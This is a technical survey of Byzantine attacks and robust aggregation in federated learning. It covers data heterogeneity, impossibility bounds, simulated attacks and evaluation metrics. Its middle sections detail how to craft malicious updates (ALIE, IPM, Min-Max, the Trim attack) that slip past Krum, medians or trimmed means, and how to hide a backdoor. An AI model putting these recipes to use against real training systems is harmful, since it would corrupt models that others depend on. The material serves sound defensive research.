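A robust rule can fail even with no attacker present. Suppose ten honest workers each hold images of a different MNIST digit and train a linear classifier that initially gives every digit a probability of 10%. Suppose also that one pixel has brightness 1 in sevens and 0.2 in all other digits. The gradient for the weight connecting this pixel to the answer "seven" is the pixel's brightness times the difference between the predicted probability and the correct one, which is 1 for a seven and 0 for any other digit.

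For the weight that connects the pixel to the answer "seven", the worker with the sevens sends a gradient of 1 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.9, and the other nine workers each send 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The average is −0.072. Training moves against the gradient, so averaging raises the weight, as it should. The median is 0.02, and the trimmed mean with f = 1 drops the −0.9 and also returns 0.02, so both rules lower the weight. Both rules also return 0.02 for the weights that connect the same pixel to the other nine answers. The pixel's effect on all ten answers therefore changes equally, and the model learns nothing about sevens from that pixel.

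An attacker benefits from the same spread. The honest values for the first weight run from −0.9 to 0.02, and a Byzantine worker can send anything in between without standing out. If every worker held all ten digits, they would all send about −0.072, and a value of −0.9 would be conspicuous. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark suite for attacks and defences, describes an attack called A Little Is Enough. It keeps the malicious updates within the variance of the honest ones, so it can do more harm when the workers' data differs.

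With IID data, honest updates differ because each worker computes its gradient on a random batch. Larger batches or momentum reduce that noise, but they don't reduce the differences caused by uneven data. A worker that has only images of the digit 7 will send an unusual gradient in every round, however many images it averages over.

As Karimireddy and colleagues argue, the server cannot tell whether an unusual update comes from an attacker or from an honest worker whose rare data is especially valuable, because the update can be identical in both cases.

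### Lost accuracy with no attacker present

Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST by training a small convolutional network with honest workers only (20 according to the main text, 24 according to the appendix). They sorted the data by label before dividing it among the workers. They also made each digit about half as frequent as the one before, so the most common digit had about 500 times as many images as the rarest. The test set had the same imbalance.

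Karimireddy and colleagues then repeated the runs with bucketing, which averages the updates in random pairs before the aggregation rule is applied. In a separate experiment, they used balanced classes and 25 workers, including five Byzantine workers that all copied the updates of one honest worker. They call this the mimic attack. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

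| Rule | IID, no attacker | Sorted and unequal, no attacker | The same with bucketing | Sorted, mimic attack | The same with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

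With no attacker, the plain average lost no accuracy on the uneven data, so the data was good enough to train an accurate model. Krum lost 8 points and the two medians lost 16 to 17 because they ignored honest workers.

These losses look milder than they were because the test set is imbalanced. Each class is half the size of the one before, so the three most common digits make up about 88% of the test set. A model that recognises only those three would have 88% accuracy on this test set but 30% on a balanced one. Karimireddy and colleagues estimate that models trained with the failing rules learned only the two or three most common digits.

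Bucketing restored 15 points of accuracy to each of the medians. Krum's gain of 3 points is less certain, since its accuracy without bucketing had a standard deviation of almost 5 points. Centered clipping was already accurate without bucketing.

The mimic attack did little damage when the data was IID, with every rule staying above 90%. On sorted data, the copied worker's update counted six times, so its digit had about seven updates behind it while every other digit had about two. No filter can remove the copies without also removing the honest original. All the robust rules did worse here than the plain average, though the plain average would fail completely if the attackers sent very long vectors instead. The runs under attack lasted only 600 steps, against 4,500 for the runs without one, so part of the difference between the two halves of the table reflects shorter training.

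Bucketing averages updates in groups of s, which cuts the variance between honest averages by a factor of s but can also multiply the Byzantine share by s. With 25 workers, five of them attackers, pairs produce 13 averages, of which up to five are corrupted. Groups of three produce nine averages, and most of these are corrupted if each attacker lands in a different group.

Karimireddy and colleagues also recorded which updates Krum selected in a run with 20 workers. Without bucketing, it almost always selected one from a Byzantine worker. The Byzantine workers computed honest gradients on data with false labels. Krum probably selected their updates because they could use the whole dataset, which made their updates more alike than those of honest workers, who each had one or two digits. With bucketing, Krum's selections were spread more evenly across the workers.

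### The error that no rule can remove

Better rules can reduce these losses only up to a point. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated the limit using two numbers, G and B, to describe heterogeneity. They assume that for every possible model,

spread of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B² · ‖g‖²,

where g is the average honest gradient. The older assumption has only the constant G², and even simple problems violate it. Take two workers that fit a line through the origin with slope w by least squares. One holds the point (1, 0) and the other the point (0, 1). Their gradients are w and 0, so the spread is w²/4, which grows without limit as w does. No constant G² can cover it, but G = 0 and B = 1 describe it exactly, because ‖g‖² is also w²/4.

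Their theorem covers smooth, strongly convex losses and has two parts. No algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless the Byzantine share satisfies

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

Below that share, no algorithm can guarantee that the final model's loss on the honest data is within less than

(1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

of the lowest possible value, where μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss.

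With B = 0, the limit on the share of Byzantine workers is the usual one half. It falls to a quarter with B² = 2 and to a tenth with B² = 8. With 20 workers, B² = 2, G² = 0.8 and μ = 0.1, the unavoidable excess loss is 0.06 with one Byzantine worker, 0.17 with two and 1.0 with four. With five, the share reaches a quarter and no guarantee is possible. If B were 0 and the other values stayed the same, four Byzantine workers would cause an unavoidable excess loss of only 0.33.

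The proof formalises the argument about unusual honest workers. Suppose f workers have data that strongly favours a model z, another f have data that strongly favours the model 0, and the rest have data that weakly favours 0. Either of the first two groups could be Byzantine, and the server receives the same updates in both cases. If the first group is Byzantine, the best model for the honest workers is 0. If the second group is, the best model lies towards z. Any model the server returns is therefore wrong in at least one case. A larger B allows the remaining workers' data to favour 0 more weakly, so the two best models can be further apart. Once the Byzantine share reaches 1/(2 + B²), the distance between them has no limit.

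Allouah and colleagues tested for this breakdown on MNIST. Ten honest workers each held images of one digit and trained a logistic regression model, while one to nine Byzantine workers sent gradients with reversed signs. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed to converge once the Byzantine share exceeded a quarter, well below one half.

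The theorem gives a quarter for B² = 2, but the paper does not report a measured B for this task, so the agreement with the experiment is only suggestive. The theorem also concerns the worst dataset that fits a given G and B. In the experiment, four particular methods failed on MNIST, but another method might have succeeded.

Allouah and colleagues could only approximate G and B. They trained a model without attackers, chose a second model very far from it, and computed the spread at 101 points on the line between the two. On MNIST, the resulting error bound was far smaller than the bound that uses a constant G² alone, which was too large to be useful. In a separate test on a small regression dataset, where they could calculate the relevant constants, the bound followed the shape of the measured error. But it exceeded the starting loss when more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine,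 so in those cases it could not be used to tell whether training would help.

If a single model can fit every honest worker's data perfectly, all honest gradients are zero at that model, so G and the unavoidable error can both be zero. Large neural networks come close to this. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the optimum in this case if B² is small enough relative to the Byzantine share. When they widened their MNIST network, their measured B² fell.

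### Group bias and Dirichlet on Fashion-MNIST

The choice between two uneven divisions of the data can matter as much as the choice between an even and an uneven one. Khan and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean and 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, under the Stat-Opt attack described in the previous section.

| Division | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Loss in points |
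|---|---|---|---|
| Group bias, b = 0.1 (IID) | 89% | 84% | 5 |
| Group bias, b = 0.9 | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86% | 59% | 27 |

As the group-bias division becomes more uneven, accuracy falls from 84% to 75% under attack and from 89% to 84% without one, so more than half of the drop occurs even without an attack. With the Dirichlet division, accuracy under attack falls from 80% to 59%, and only 2 of those 21 points are lost without an attack. A paper that tested only with group bias would therefore report that heterogeneity slightly weakens the trimmed mean, but one that used only Dirichlet would find that it triples the accuracy lost to the attack.

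Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the workers within a group are. Under group bias, the 100 workers form ten groups of ten. Workers in the same group draw their images from the same mixture of classes, so their data is IID and their updates should be close together. Under Dirichlet, every worker has its own mixture, so honest updates are more scattered.

The attack does three times as much damage under Dirichlet with α = 0.1 as under group bias with b = 0.9, but probably not because the Dirichlet setting is more uneven. We can measure a worker's skew by adding up the squared differences between its class shares and an even 10%. A worker with a single class scores 0.90. Every worker under group bias with b = 0.9 scores about 0.71, while workers under Dirichlet with α = 0.1 average 0.45, so the typical Dirichlet worker has less skewed data.

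The calculation doesn't rule out the amount of data per worker as a cause. The Dirichlet division in this experiment gave workers very different numbers of images, and a worker with few images sends a noisier update. Khan and colleagues did not run a Dirichlet division with equal amounts of data per worker, which would separate the two effects.

The gap between the two methods also depends on the defence. Khan and colleagues compared milder settings of both methods for FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack. The repaired model ended 7 points below the original at b = 0.3 and 12.6 points below it at b = 0.7. With the Dirichlet method, the shortfalls were 8.2 points at α = 0.7 and 13.3 at α = 0.3, so the choice of method changed the shortfall by about one point.

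## How are Byzantine attacks simulated?

In nearly all of these experiments, a single program simulates every worker, the server and the attacker. A few lines of code simulate the Byzantine workers by inserting chosen vectors among the honest updates, and the difficulty of the test depends on which vectors are chosen. Two papers may both report 20% Byzantine workers on CIFAR-10, even though one used random noise and the other used a vector calculated to get past the aggregation rule it was testing.

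### One round with an attacker

The program computes every honest worker's update and passes some or all of these updates to an attack function, which returns one vector. The program then adds f copies of that vector to the honest updates and passes the full set to the aggregation rule. The server uses the result to update the model before the next round. In an example from González and colleagues, one variable f sets both the number of copies and the number of values the trimmed mean drops at each end, so the rule uses the exact number of attackers, which a real server would have to guess.

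Having every Byzantine worker send the same vector is easy to program and also helps the attacker. With n = 50 and f = 12, Krum scores each update by its squared distances to the 36 nearest others. A Byzantine update has 11 copies at distance zero, so only its 25 distances to honest updates add to its score, while all 36 distances add to an honest update's score.

A program that sends identical copies of one vector can't simulate some coordinated attacks. For example, the two-worker attack that Krum was designed to stop needs two different vectors. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) suggests another mixed group of attackers, in which one sends a huge vector in case the server uses a plain average and the rest make small changes aimed at robust rules.

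Programs also differ in whether they add Byzantine workers to the honest ones or convert some of the honest ones. With the library of González and colleagues, the researcher divides the data among the honest workers and then adds the attackers, so ten honest workers and two attackers make n = 12 and no training data is lost. Khan and colleagues instead made 20 of their 100 workers Byzantine, which removed those workers' honest data from training.

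The choice of Byzantine worker also matters when workers hold very different amounts of data. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on three of the FLamby medical datasets, with four or six hospitals each. Choosing the attacker at random would have hidden the differences between hospitals in the noise between runs, so Malkani made every hospital the attacker in turn, and then every pair of hospitals (15 pairs when there are six hospitals).

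### What makes an attacker strong

An omniscient attacker reads every honest update of the current round before choosing its own. A weaker attacker knows only what its own workers know: their data, the updates they would have sent, and the model the server sends to everyone. An attacker may also know the aggregation rule, such as the trimmed mean, without seeing any honest updates. Khan and colleagues normally give the attacker both kinds of knowledge, but in some tests they withhold the honest updates.

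Attackers can collude or act alone. Colluding workers can pool their data to estimate what honest updates look like, and they can agree to send the same vector. The number of attackers also matters, and simulations commonly use 20% of the workers. In most simulations, the same share of workers attacks in every round, but that share could vary in a system that picks a few workers at random each round.

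An attacker that controls a worker's software can send the server any vector. An attacker that can only tamper with the training data has much less freedom, because the worker still computes its update by the normal procedure. Khan and colleagues call the first kind of attack model poisoning and the second data poisoning, which they treat as much weaker. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need access to the worker's device, since it could intercept the updates on their way to the server.

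The attacks below aim to lower accuracy on all inputs. Baruch and colleagues call that goal "not very interesting", because the attacker gains nothing from it and the server would detect it. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted their paper, disagreed in a published review, giving the example of a company that sabotages a competitor's training. The alternative goal is to plant a backdoor, a hidden wrong behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

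The table lists the standard attacks. In it, h is the average of the honest updates and σ is their standard deviation in each coordinate.

| Attack | What a Byzantine worker sends | Must see honest updates? | Must know the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | random numbers with mean 0 | no | no |
| Sign flipping | its own update reversed, or −h | no for the first, yes for the second | no |
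| Label flipping | an update computed on false labels | no | no |
| Inner product manipulation (IPM) | −ε·h | yes | no |
| A Little Is Enough (ALIE) | h + z·σ or h − z·σ | yes, or estimates h and σ | no |
| Mimic | a copy of one honest worker's update | yes | no |
| Krum attack | −λ·sign(h), with the largest λ that Krum accepts | yes, or estimates | yes |
| Trim attack | values beyond the honest range, on the side opposed to h | yes, or estimates | yes |
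| Min-Max and Min-Sum | h + γ·p, with the largest γ within a distance limit | yes | no |
| Opt-IPM and Opt-ALIE | IPM or ALIE with the most harmful ε or z | yes | yes |

### Noise, reversed signs and false labels

Gaussian noise simulates a broken machine by replacing the worker's update with a vector of random numbers that have mean zero and a variance the researcher sets. If 12 of 50 workers each draw their own noise, the noise in a plain average has 0.07 times the standard deviation of a single worker's noise. If all 12 send the same random vector, the factor is 0.24. Either way, the noise has no preferred direction, so much of it cancels out over many rounds. It does serious harm only when the variance is large, and then the vectors are so long that a robust rule can easily reject them.

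In Malkani's version of sign flipping, each Byzantine worker reverses its own update and needs no knowledge of the others. The function in the library of González and colleagues reverses the honest average instead. With 12 attackers among 50 workers, a plain average then returns

(38h − 12h)/50 = 0.52h.

Even with no defence, the server still moves the model in the right direction at about half speed. Sign flipping can reverse a plain average only if the attackers are in the majority or also lengthen their vectors.

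In label flipping, the program changes the labels before the Byzantine workers compute their updates. Malkani replaces label y by (C − 1) − y, where C is the number of classes, so on MNIST a seven is labeled as a two. If C is odd, the middle class keeps its correct label. The MBZUAI article *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* describes a variant that flips labels randomly.

The attacker computes an ordinary gradient from false labels, so it can't freely choose the gradient's length or direction. With IID data and 12 label flippers among 50 workers, 76% of the labels remain correct, so even a model trained by plain averaging should learn to rank the right digit first. The attack is harder to spot when the data is sorted by label, because a worker that holds only sevens marked as twos sends an update no more unusual than an honest worker's.

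About 40% of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed use simple attacks such as these or bit flipping, which inverts bits of the update. Khan and colleagues consider it a mistake to test only against simple attacks, because earlier studies had found that they perform poorly even when the attacker has every other advantage. Some of the 40% may have used stronger attacks as well, since the survey says only that these papers "opt for" simple ones.

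Using a stronger attack takes little extra work today because the benchmark suite Blades has IPM, ALIE and an adaptive attack built in, alongside noise, sign flipping and label flipping.

### Hiding among honest updates

A Byzantine vector can exploit the variation among honest updates. Suppose honest updates scatter independently around their average h, each at a distance of about r from it. Two honest updates are then about 1.41r apart, but h is only about r from each of them. Any Byzantine vector within r of h is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so a rule such as Krum would rank it as the best update.

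Cong Xie and two colleagues proposed inner product manipulation in 2019. The inner product of two vectors is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, and training makes progress as long as the server's result has a positive inner product with h. Each attacker sends −ε·h to try to make that inner product negative. Against a plain average with 12 attackers among 50, this works only if ε exceeds 38/12, or about 3.2. Malkani uses ε = 0.5, which is milder than sign flipping and would leave a plain average at 0.64h.

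The small ε is meant to defeat robust rules. The distance from −0.5h to the honest average is 1.5 times the length of h, so the Byzantine vector looks more central than an honest update whenever r is larger than that distance. This happens when workers use small batches, when their data is uneven, and late in training, when h is short. If Krum then selects the Byzantine vector, the server takes a step in the direction opposite to h.

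The Mimic attack exploits uneven data in another way, by having all attackers copy one honest worker. Karimireddy and colleagues have the attackers first watch the honest updates for a while to find the direction in which those updates vary most. The attackers then pick a worker whose updates lie far out in that direction and copy it for the rest of training.

### A Little Is Enough

ALIE shifts every coordinate of the honest average by z standard deviations. Baruch and colleagues add the shift and Malkani subtracts it. Either sign works because the shift isn't chosen to oppose the gradient. The shift is small but has the same sign in every coordinate and every round, so it doesn't cancel out as noise does. To measure how much shift a model can tolerate, Baruch and colleagues applied it to all workers and averaged the results without a defence. A shift of half a standard deviation lowered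 accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST.

The attacker wants the largest z that still passes as normal. Baruch and colleagues reason from the median. The f attackers all send the same value, and if enough honest workers happen to lie beyond it, that value becomes the median. A majority of n workers is n/2 + 1, rounded down, so the attackers need

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

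honest workers on the far side. If honest values follow a normal distribution, a table of that distribution gives the matching z. In the version of the paper from February 2019, z is the largest value for which

Φ(z) < (n − s)/n,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. With 24 attackers among 50 workers, s is 2, the ratio is 0.96 and z is 1.75.

With n = 50 and f = 12, s is 26 − 12 = 14. The ratio is 36/50 = 0.72, which gives z = 0.58. One of the NeurIPS reviewers instead wrote the bound as (n − f − s)/(n − f), which counts only honest workers. That ratio is 24/38 = 0.63, which gives z = 0.34.

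The reviewer's formula is better because the 14 workers must come from the 38 honest ones. At z = 0.34, about 14 of the 38 lie beyond the attackers' value, as required, but at z = 0.58 only 10 or 11 do. A paper that reports an "ALIE attack" with 12 attackers among 50 workers may therefore have used either of two quite different shifts.

It may also have used neither. In their MNIST test, Baruch and colleagues had 12 attackers among 51 workers and set z = 1.5, although the February formula gives 0.60 for those numbers. The larger value can be justified when the defense is Bulyan, because its first stage selects 27 updates here, and the formula gives 1.45 if all 12 attackers are among them. For the trimmed mean or the median, z = 1.5 is much larger than the argument justifies. Researchers need to report z itself, since the name of the attack doesn't determine its value.

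The formula breaks down for n = 6 and f = 1. A majority is four, so the attacker needs three honest workers on its side. The February formula gives (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5, and half of a normal distribution lies below z = 0, so the attacker sends the exact mean. This doesn't test a robust rule and may even help it, since the mean is what the rule is meant to estimate. The same happens for every even n with one attacker, even with a hundred workers. The reviewer's version also fails for six workers, because it gives z = −0.25 and no positive shift meets the condition.

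Malkani encountered this case with four and six hospitals. He marked the runs with z = 0 as degenerate, left them out of the average over real attacks, and added a variant with z fixed at 1. Including the harmless z = 0 runs would have raised every rule's average accuracy under attack.

Baruch and colleagues use the same range to hide a backdoor. The attacker starts from the mean of its workers' models and trains on the backdoor examples, with a penalty that grows quickly once a parameter leaves the range from h − zσ to h + zσ. It then clips any parameter still outside the range and sends the result. They set z to only 0.2 so that the model would keep working on ordinary inputs.

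### Searching for the most harmful vector

ALIE can serve against several rules at once. Other attacks choose the vector by solving an optimisation problem, often for one particular rule.

The 2020 paper by Fang and other co-authors, which also introduced the group-bias division, starts from the sign of h in each coordinate, that is, from whether honest training would push the parameter up or down. The attacker tries to move the server's result as far as possible the other way. Against Krum, it sends −λ·sign(h). It starts with a large λ, runs Krum on its own computer, and halves λ until Krum selects the Byzantine vector. (Khan and colleagues print the formula with one minus sign too many, which would push the model forwards.)

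In the Trim attack, the version for the trimmed mean, the attackers send values outside the honest range. They send values below the smallest honest one in each coordinate where h is positive, and above the largest where h is negative. The trimmed mean discards all of these values, but it also discards f honest values at the opposite end, which biases the average of the rest toward the attackers' side. An attacker who can't see the honest updates estimates their mean and standard deviation from its own workers and sends values three to four standard deviations from that mean.

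Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr published Min-Max and Min-Sum in 2021. Both attacks send

b = h + γ·p,

where p is a direction opposed to honest training, such as −h divided by its length, −sign(h) or −σ. The attacker looks for the largest γ that keeps b within a limit. For Min-Max, the limit is the largest distance between two honest updates:

maxᵢ ‖b − xᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

Min-Sum instead limits the sum of squared distances from b to all honest updates. The limit is the largest such sum for any honest update:

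Σᵢ ‖b − xᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖².

An attacker can use either attack without knowing the aggregation rule. If the honest updates scatter evenly, both attacks allow b to be about as far from h as an honest update is. For p = −σ, this is a shift of roughly one standard deviation. Uneven data widens the limits because a single unusual honest worker raises the maximum on the right-hand side. A third version from the same paper uses the aggregation rule to search for the largest γ that gets past it.

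The most harmful attack depends on the aggregation rule. The table shows this for 50 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, in an idealised case where honest values are independent and normally distributed. Shifts are in standard deviations per coordinate. The attackers in the last row send values 3.5 standard deviations from the mean.

| Attack | Shift of the plain average | Shift of the trimmed mean | Update that Krum selects |
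|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE, z = 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.16 | Byzantine, shifted by 0.34 |
| Min-Max with p = −σ | 0.24 | 0.40 | Byzantine, shifted by about 1 |
| Trim attack | 0.84 | 0.52 | honest |

Under ALIE, the trimmed mean drops 12 honest values at each end and keeps all 12 copies, which then make up 12 of 26 values instead of 12 of 50, so trimming doubles the harm. Under the Trim attack, the trimmed mean drops every Byzantine value but is still off by half a standard deviation, more than under the other two attacks. In the 2025 tests of FoundationFL by Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, the Trim attack also caused a higher error rate than Min-Max with the ordinary trimmed mean on every dataset except CelebA. Krum, however, easily rejects the Trim attack, so a researcher who tested Krum only against that attack would report a success.

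González and colleagues automate the search for the scale with Opt-IPM and Opt-ALIE. In each round, these attacks apply the IPM or ALIE formula to the honest updates with several values of ε or z from a list, run the aggregation rule for each value, and keep the one that moves the result farthest from the honest mean. Against Krum, in the idealised case, Opt-ALIE would choose a z just below 1.37, above which Krum stops selecting the Byzantine vector. The search also avoids z = 0, provided the list contains larger values.

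The search still covers only one family of vectors and one round at a time. It also measures damage only by how far the result moves, and some movements do little harm. For example, a result that points in the right direction but is too long counts as damage, although it may only speed up training.

Khan and colleagues recommend testing every defence against the strongest published attacks and against an attack adapted to that defence. If the defence works by detecting attackers, the adapted attacker usually computes the defence's suspicion score and sends the most harmful update that stays below the threshold.

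### Is an omniscient attacker a fair test?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that attacks which need the honest updates are impractical. The attacker can't compute its vector until the slowest honest worker has finished. Servers in large systems set a deadline for each round and leave out workers that miss it, so the attacker may be left out. Searching for the best scale takes more time. Chen and colleagues also consider the usual share of attackers, 20% to 50% of workers, unrealistic because breaking into that many devices is expensive.

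One reason to simulate an omniscient attacker is that a robust rule's theoretical guarantee covers every vector an attacker could send, whatever the attacker knows. Testing the rule against a poorly informed attacker therefore provides little evidence about that guarantee. Another reason is the general security principle that a defence shouldn't depend on what the attacker doesn't know.

An attacker may not need to see much, either. Every worker receives the new model each round and can compare it with the previous one to find the direction of the server's last step. Unless an attack has already distorted that step, it is a fair estimate of h, good enough for IPM or sign flipping. ALIE also needs σ, and Baruch and colleagues propose that the attackers estimate both h and σ from the updates their own workers would have sent if they were honest.

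That estimate is rough. With 12 attackers, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.29 standard deviations in each coordinate, nearly as much as the intended shift of 0.34. The attack can still work because the errors are positive in some coordinates and negative in others, while the shift always has the same sign. A single attacker has only one update, so it can't measure the spread. If the data is uneven across workers, the attackers' updates may look nothing like the honest ones. Baruch and colleagues assume IID data and a "representative portion" of the workers, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked what portion that would be. The same reviewer noted that they hadn't said whether the 12 attackers in their experiments had seen the honest updates. If the attackers had, the experiments would not support the claim that the attack works without seeing those updates.

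The deadline argument is strongest for phones and other devices that a server selects in large numbers. When six hospitals all take part in every round, the server has to wait for the slowest one anyway. The attacker would still need to read the other hospitals' updates, which an encrypted connection would normally prevent.

Omniscient attacks are not necessarily the worst case. In the idealised example, an attacker that sees everything and sends ALIE with z = 0.34 shifts the trimmed mean by 0.16 standard deviations. An attacker that sees no honest updates, but knows the aggregation rule and can estimate the updates' mean and spread reasonably well, could shift it by about 0.52 with the Trim attack. Which vector the attacker sends matters more here than how much it sees of the honest workers. A rule that survives one omniscient attack has therefore been tested against only one of the vectors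 its guarantee covers.

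## Which measurements show that a method resists?

Most papers measure resistance by test accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the trained model classifies correctly. Accuracy changes from round to round, so researchers have to choose which round to report, as well as which other run to compare it with. These choices can determine whether a method appears to resist an attack.

Take four invented training runs of 100 rounds, with test accuracy in percent:

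| Run | Round 20 | Round 40 | Round 60 | Round 80 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain average | 65 | 76 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| Attack A, plain average | 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Attack A, robust rule | 60 | 74 | 66 | 54 | 44 |
| Attack B, robust rule | 55 | 63 | 66 | 67 | 67 |

Let Aₜ be the accuracy of the robust rule after round t, T the last round, C the clean accuracy, and U the accuracy under the same attack with no defence. For attack A, the usual measurements give these values:

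| Measurement | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | A_T | 44% |
| Best accuracy | highest Aₜ | 74% |
| Mean over the last k readings | average of the last k values of Aₜ | 49% for k = 2 |
| Accuracy drop | C − A_T | 36 points |
| Accuracy recovery | (A_T − U)/(C − U) | 40% |
| Rounds to a target τ | first t with Aₜ ≥ τ | 40 for τ = 70% |
| Worst-case maximal accuracy | lowest, over all attacks, of the highest Aₜ | 67%, from attack B |

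A paper could truthfully report that this rule reached 74% under attack A and passed 70% within 40 rounds, even though the final model was at 44%.

### Which round to report

Final accuracy describes the model the server ends up with, but accuracy often changes by a few points between rounds, so the last round may be unusually good. Averaging the last several rounds reduces this noise. If accuracy fluctuates independently from round to round with a standard deviation of 2 points, the mean of ten rounds has a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points. But the mean overstates final accuracy when a run is still getting worse. If accuracy falls by one point per round, a ten-round mean is 4.5 points higher than the final value.

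Best accuracy overstates a run's typical accuracy because it comes from the round where chance helped most. With the same fluctuation around 70%, the best of 100 readings will be about 75%. The overstatement is even larger if accuracy rises and then collapses. The researcher finds the best round by testing every model on labelled examples, but a server that receives only updates has no such examples. It can't rely on the workers to test the model either, because the Byzantine ones can lie.

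A server with trusted examples could save its best model and return to it. *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) builds on a system that makes a similar choice in each round. Several groups of workers each produce a candidate model, and the system keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a public validation set. Best accuracy is a fair measure for a method that includes such a step, as long as the validation examples are separate from the test examples.

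*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) shows a decline late in training. It tests a trimmed mean with random noise added for privacy, when 25% of the workers are Byzantine. Early in training, this method was about as accurate as a robust method without the noise, which reached an accuracy of 0.767. The noisy method's accuracy then gradually fell to about 0.65, no better than plain averaging under the same attack.

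*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages each run's results over the last ten rounds and doesn't substitute an earlier maximum if the run collapses. It tests its own aggregation rule, also called FUSE, and seven other methods, with five runs for each attack. But the averages across runs include only those that reached the end. On MNIST under the Min-Max attack, the trimmed mean's 48.6% comes from three of the five runs. The two missing runs probably did worse, so even this low figure may overstate how well the trimmed mean resists the attack.

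### Comparing with a clean run

Huang and colleagues call the accuracy drop the "accuracy decline impact". Its value depends on which clean run the researcher subtracts from. In the tests by Sun and colleagues on AGNews, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, Krum had an accuracy of 72.7% without an attack and 77.2% under sign flipping. Compared with its own clean run, its drop is −4.5 points, as if the attack had helped. The same system without a defence had a clean accuracy of 81.5%, and compared with that, Krum lost about 4 points. Subtracting from a rule's own clean run hides the accuracy that the rule costs when nobody attacks. (A clean run may also include honest data from the workers that later turn Byzantine, which the leave-out control removes from the comparison.)

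Once a rule's accuracy has fallen to the level of random guessing, a stronger attack also produces no larger drop. In *ProDiGy* (2025), which tests a new defence on CIFAR-10 with three Byzantine workers out of ten, several older rules often fell to about 10% on uneven data, which is the level of random guessing for that dataset.

Accuracy recovery is 0% when the defence achieved nothing and 100% when it matched the clean run. In the privacy experiment, clean accuracy was 0.84, and plain averaging levelled off at 0.65 to 0.68 under attack. The robust method without noise reached 0.767, so it recovered between 54% and 62% of the loss, depending on which value we take for the undefended run. The ratio becomes meaningless when the attack does little harm. If an attack lowers accuracy from 82% to 81%, a defended run at 80% has a recovery of −100%, and one at 83% has a recovery of 200%.

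### Why attack success rate belongs to backdoors

Attack success rate sounds like a general measure, but it has a narrower meaning. A backdoor attacker picks a trigger, such as a small mark on an image, and a target label that the model should give whenever it sees the trigger. Huang and colleagues define the attack success rate as

number of triggered test examples that the model gives the target label / number of triggered test examples.

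The attack success rate cannot be computed for an attack that only aims to lower accuracy, because there is no trigger or target label. Accuracy alone does not reveal a successful backdoor, which leaves results on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. The attack success rate can also mislead when accuracy is very low. If an attack damages a ten-class model so badly that it guesses at random, the rate for any chosen label is about 10%, which looks like a successful defence. If the damaged model gives the target label to every image, the rate is 100%, although there is no backdoor. Tests of backdoor defences therefore need both measures.

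### Repair after an attack

Recovery in the sense used so far is what a rule preserves while the attack is going on. Some papers also use the word for repairing a model after training, once the server has identified the Byzantine workers. FedRecover does this with a record of the original training that contains every round's model and every worker's update. The server excludes the identified workers and trains again. To save work, it asks the remaining workers for new updates only in some rounds and estimates them in the others:

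estimated update = old update + H · (new model − old model).

Here H approximates how the worker's gradient changes when the model changes. The server requests exact updates in the opening rounds, at regular intervals after that, in the last rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormal.

Khan and colleagues retested FedRecover on models that the Stat-Opt attack had damaged. The share of lost accuracy that FedRecover restored is the repaired accuracy minus the attacked accuracy, divided by the clean accuracy minus the attacked accuracy.

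| Dataset | Clean | Attacked | Repaired | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92% | 80% | 91% | 11/12 = 92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 75.2% | 64% | 72.7% | 8.7/11.2 = 78% |

The share of lost accuracy that a method restores depends on both the remaining shortfall and how much accuracy the attack removed, so it can't be calculated from the shortfalls of 11 points on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10 alone. In a separate FEMNIST experiment in the same paper, accuracy fell from 82% to 66% under attack and recovered to 74%. This restored half of the loss and left a shortfall of 8 points, compared with 11 in the other FEMNIST experiment.

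These shares are not comparable with the accuracy recovery of an aggregation rule, because the server had already used the trimmed mean during the attacked training. The 12 points lost on MNIST are the accuracy that the trimmed mean failed to preserve. Some of the shortfall is also unrelated to the attack. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, FedRecover failed to reach the original accuracy even when all workers had been honest in the original training, which Khan and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated updates.

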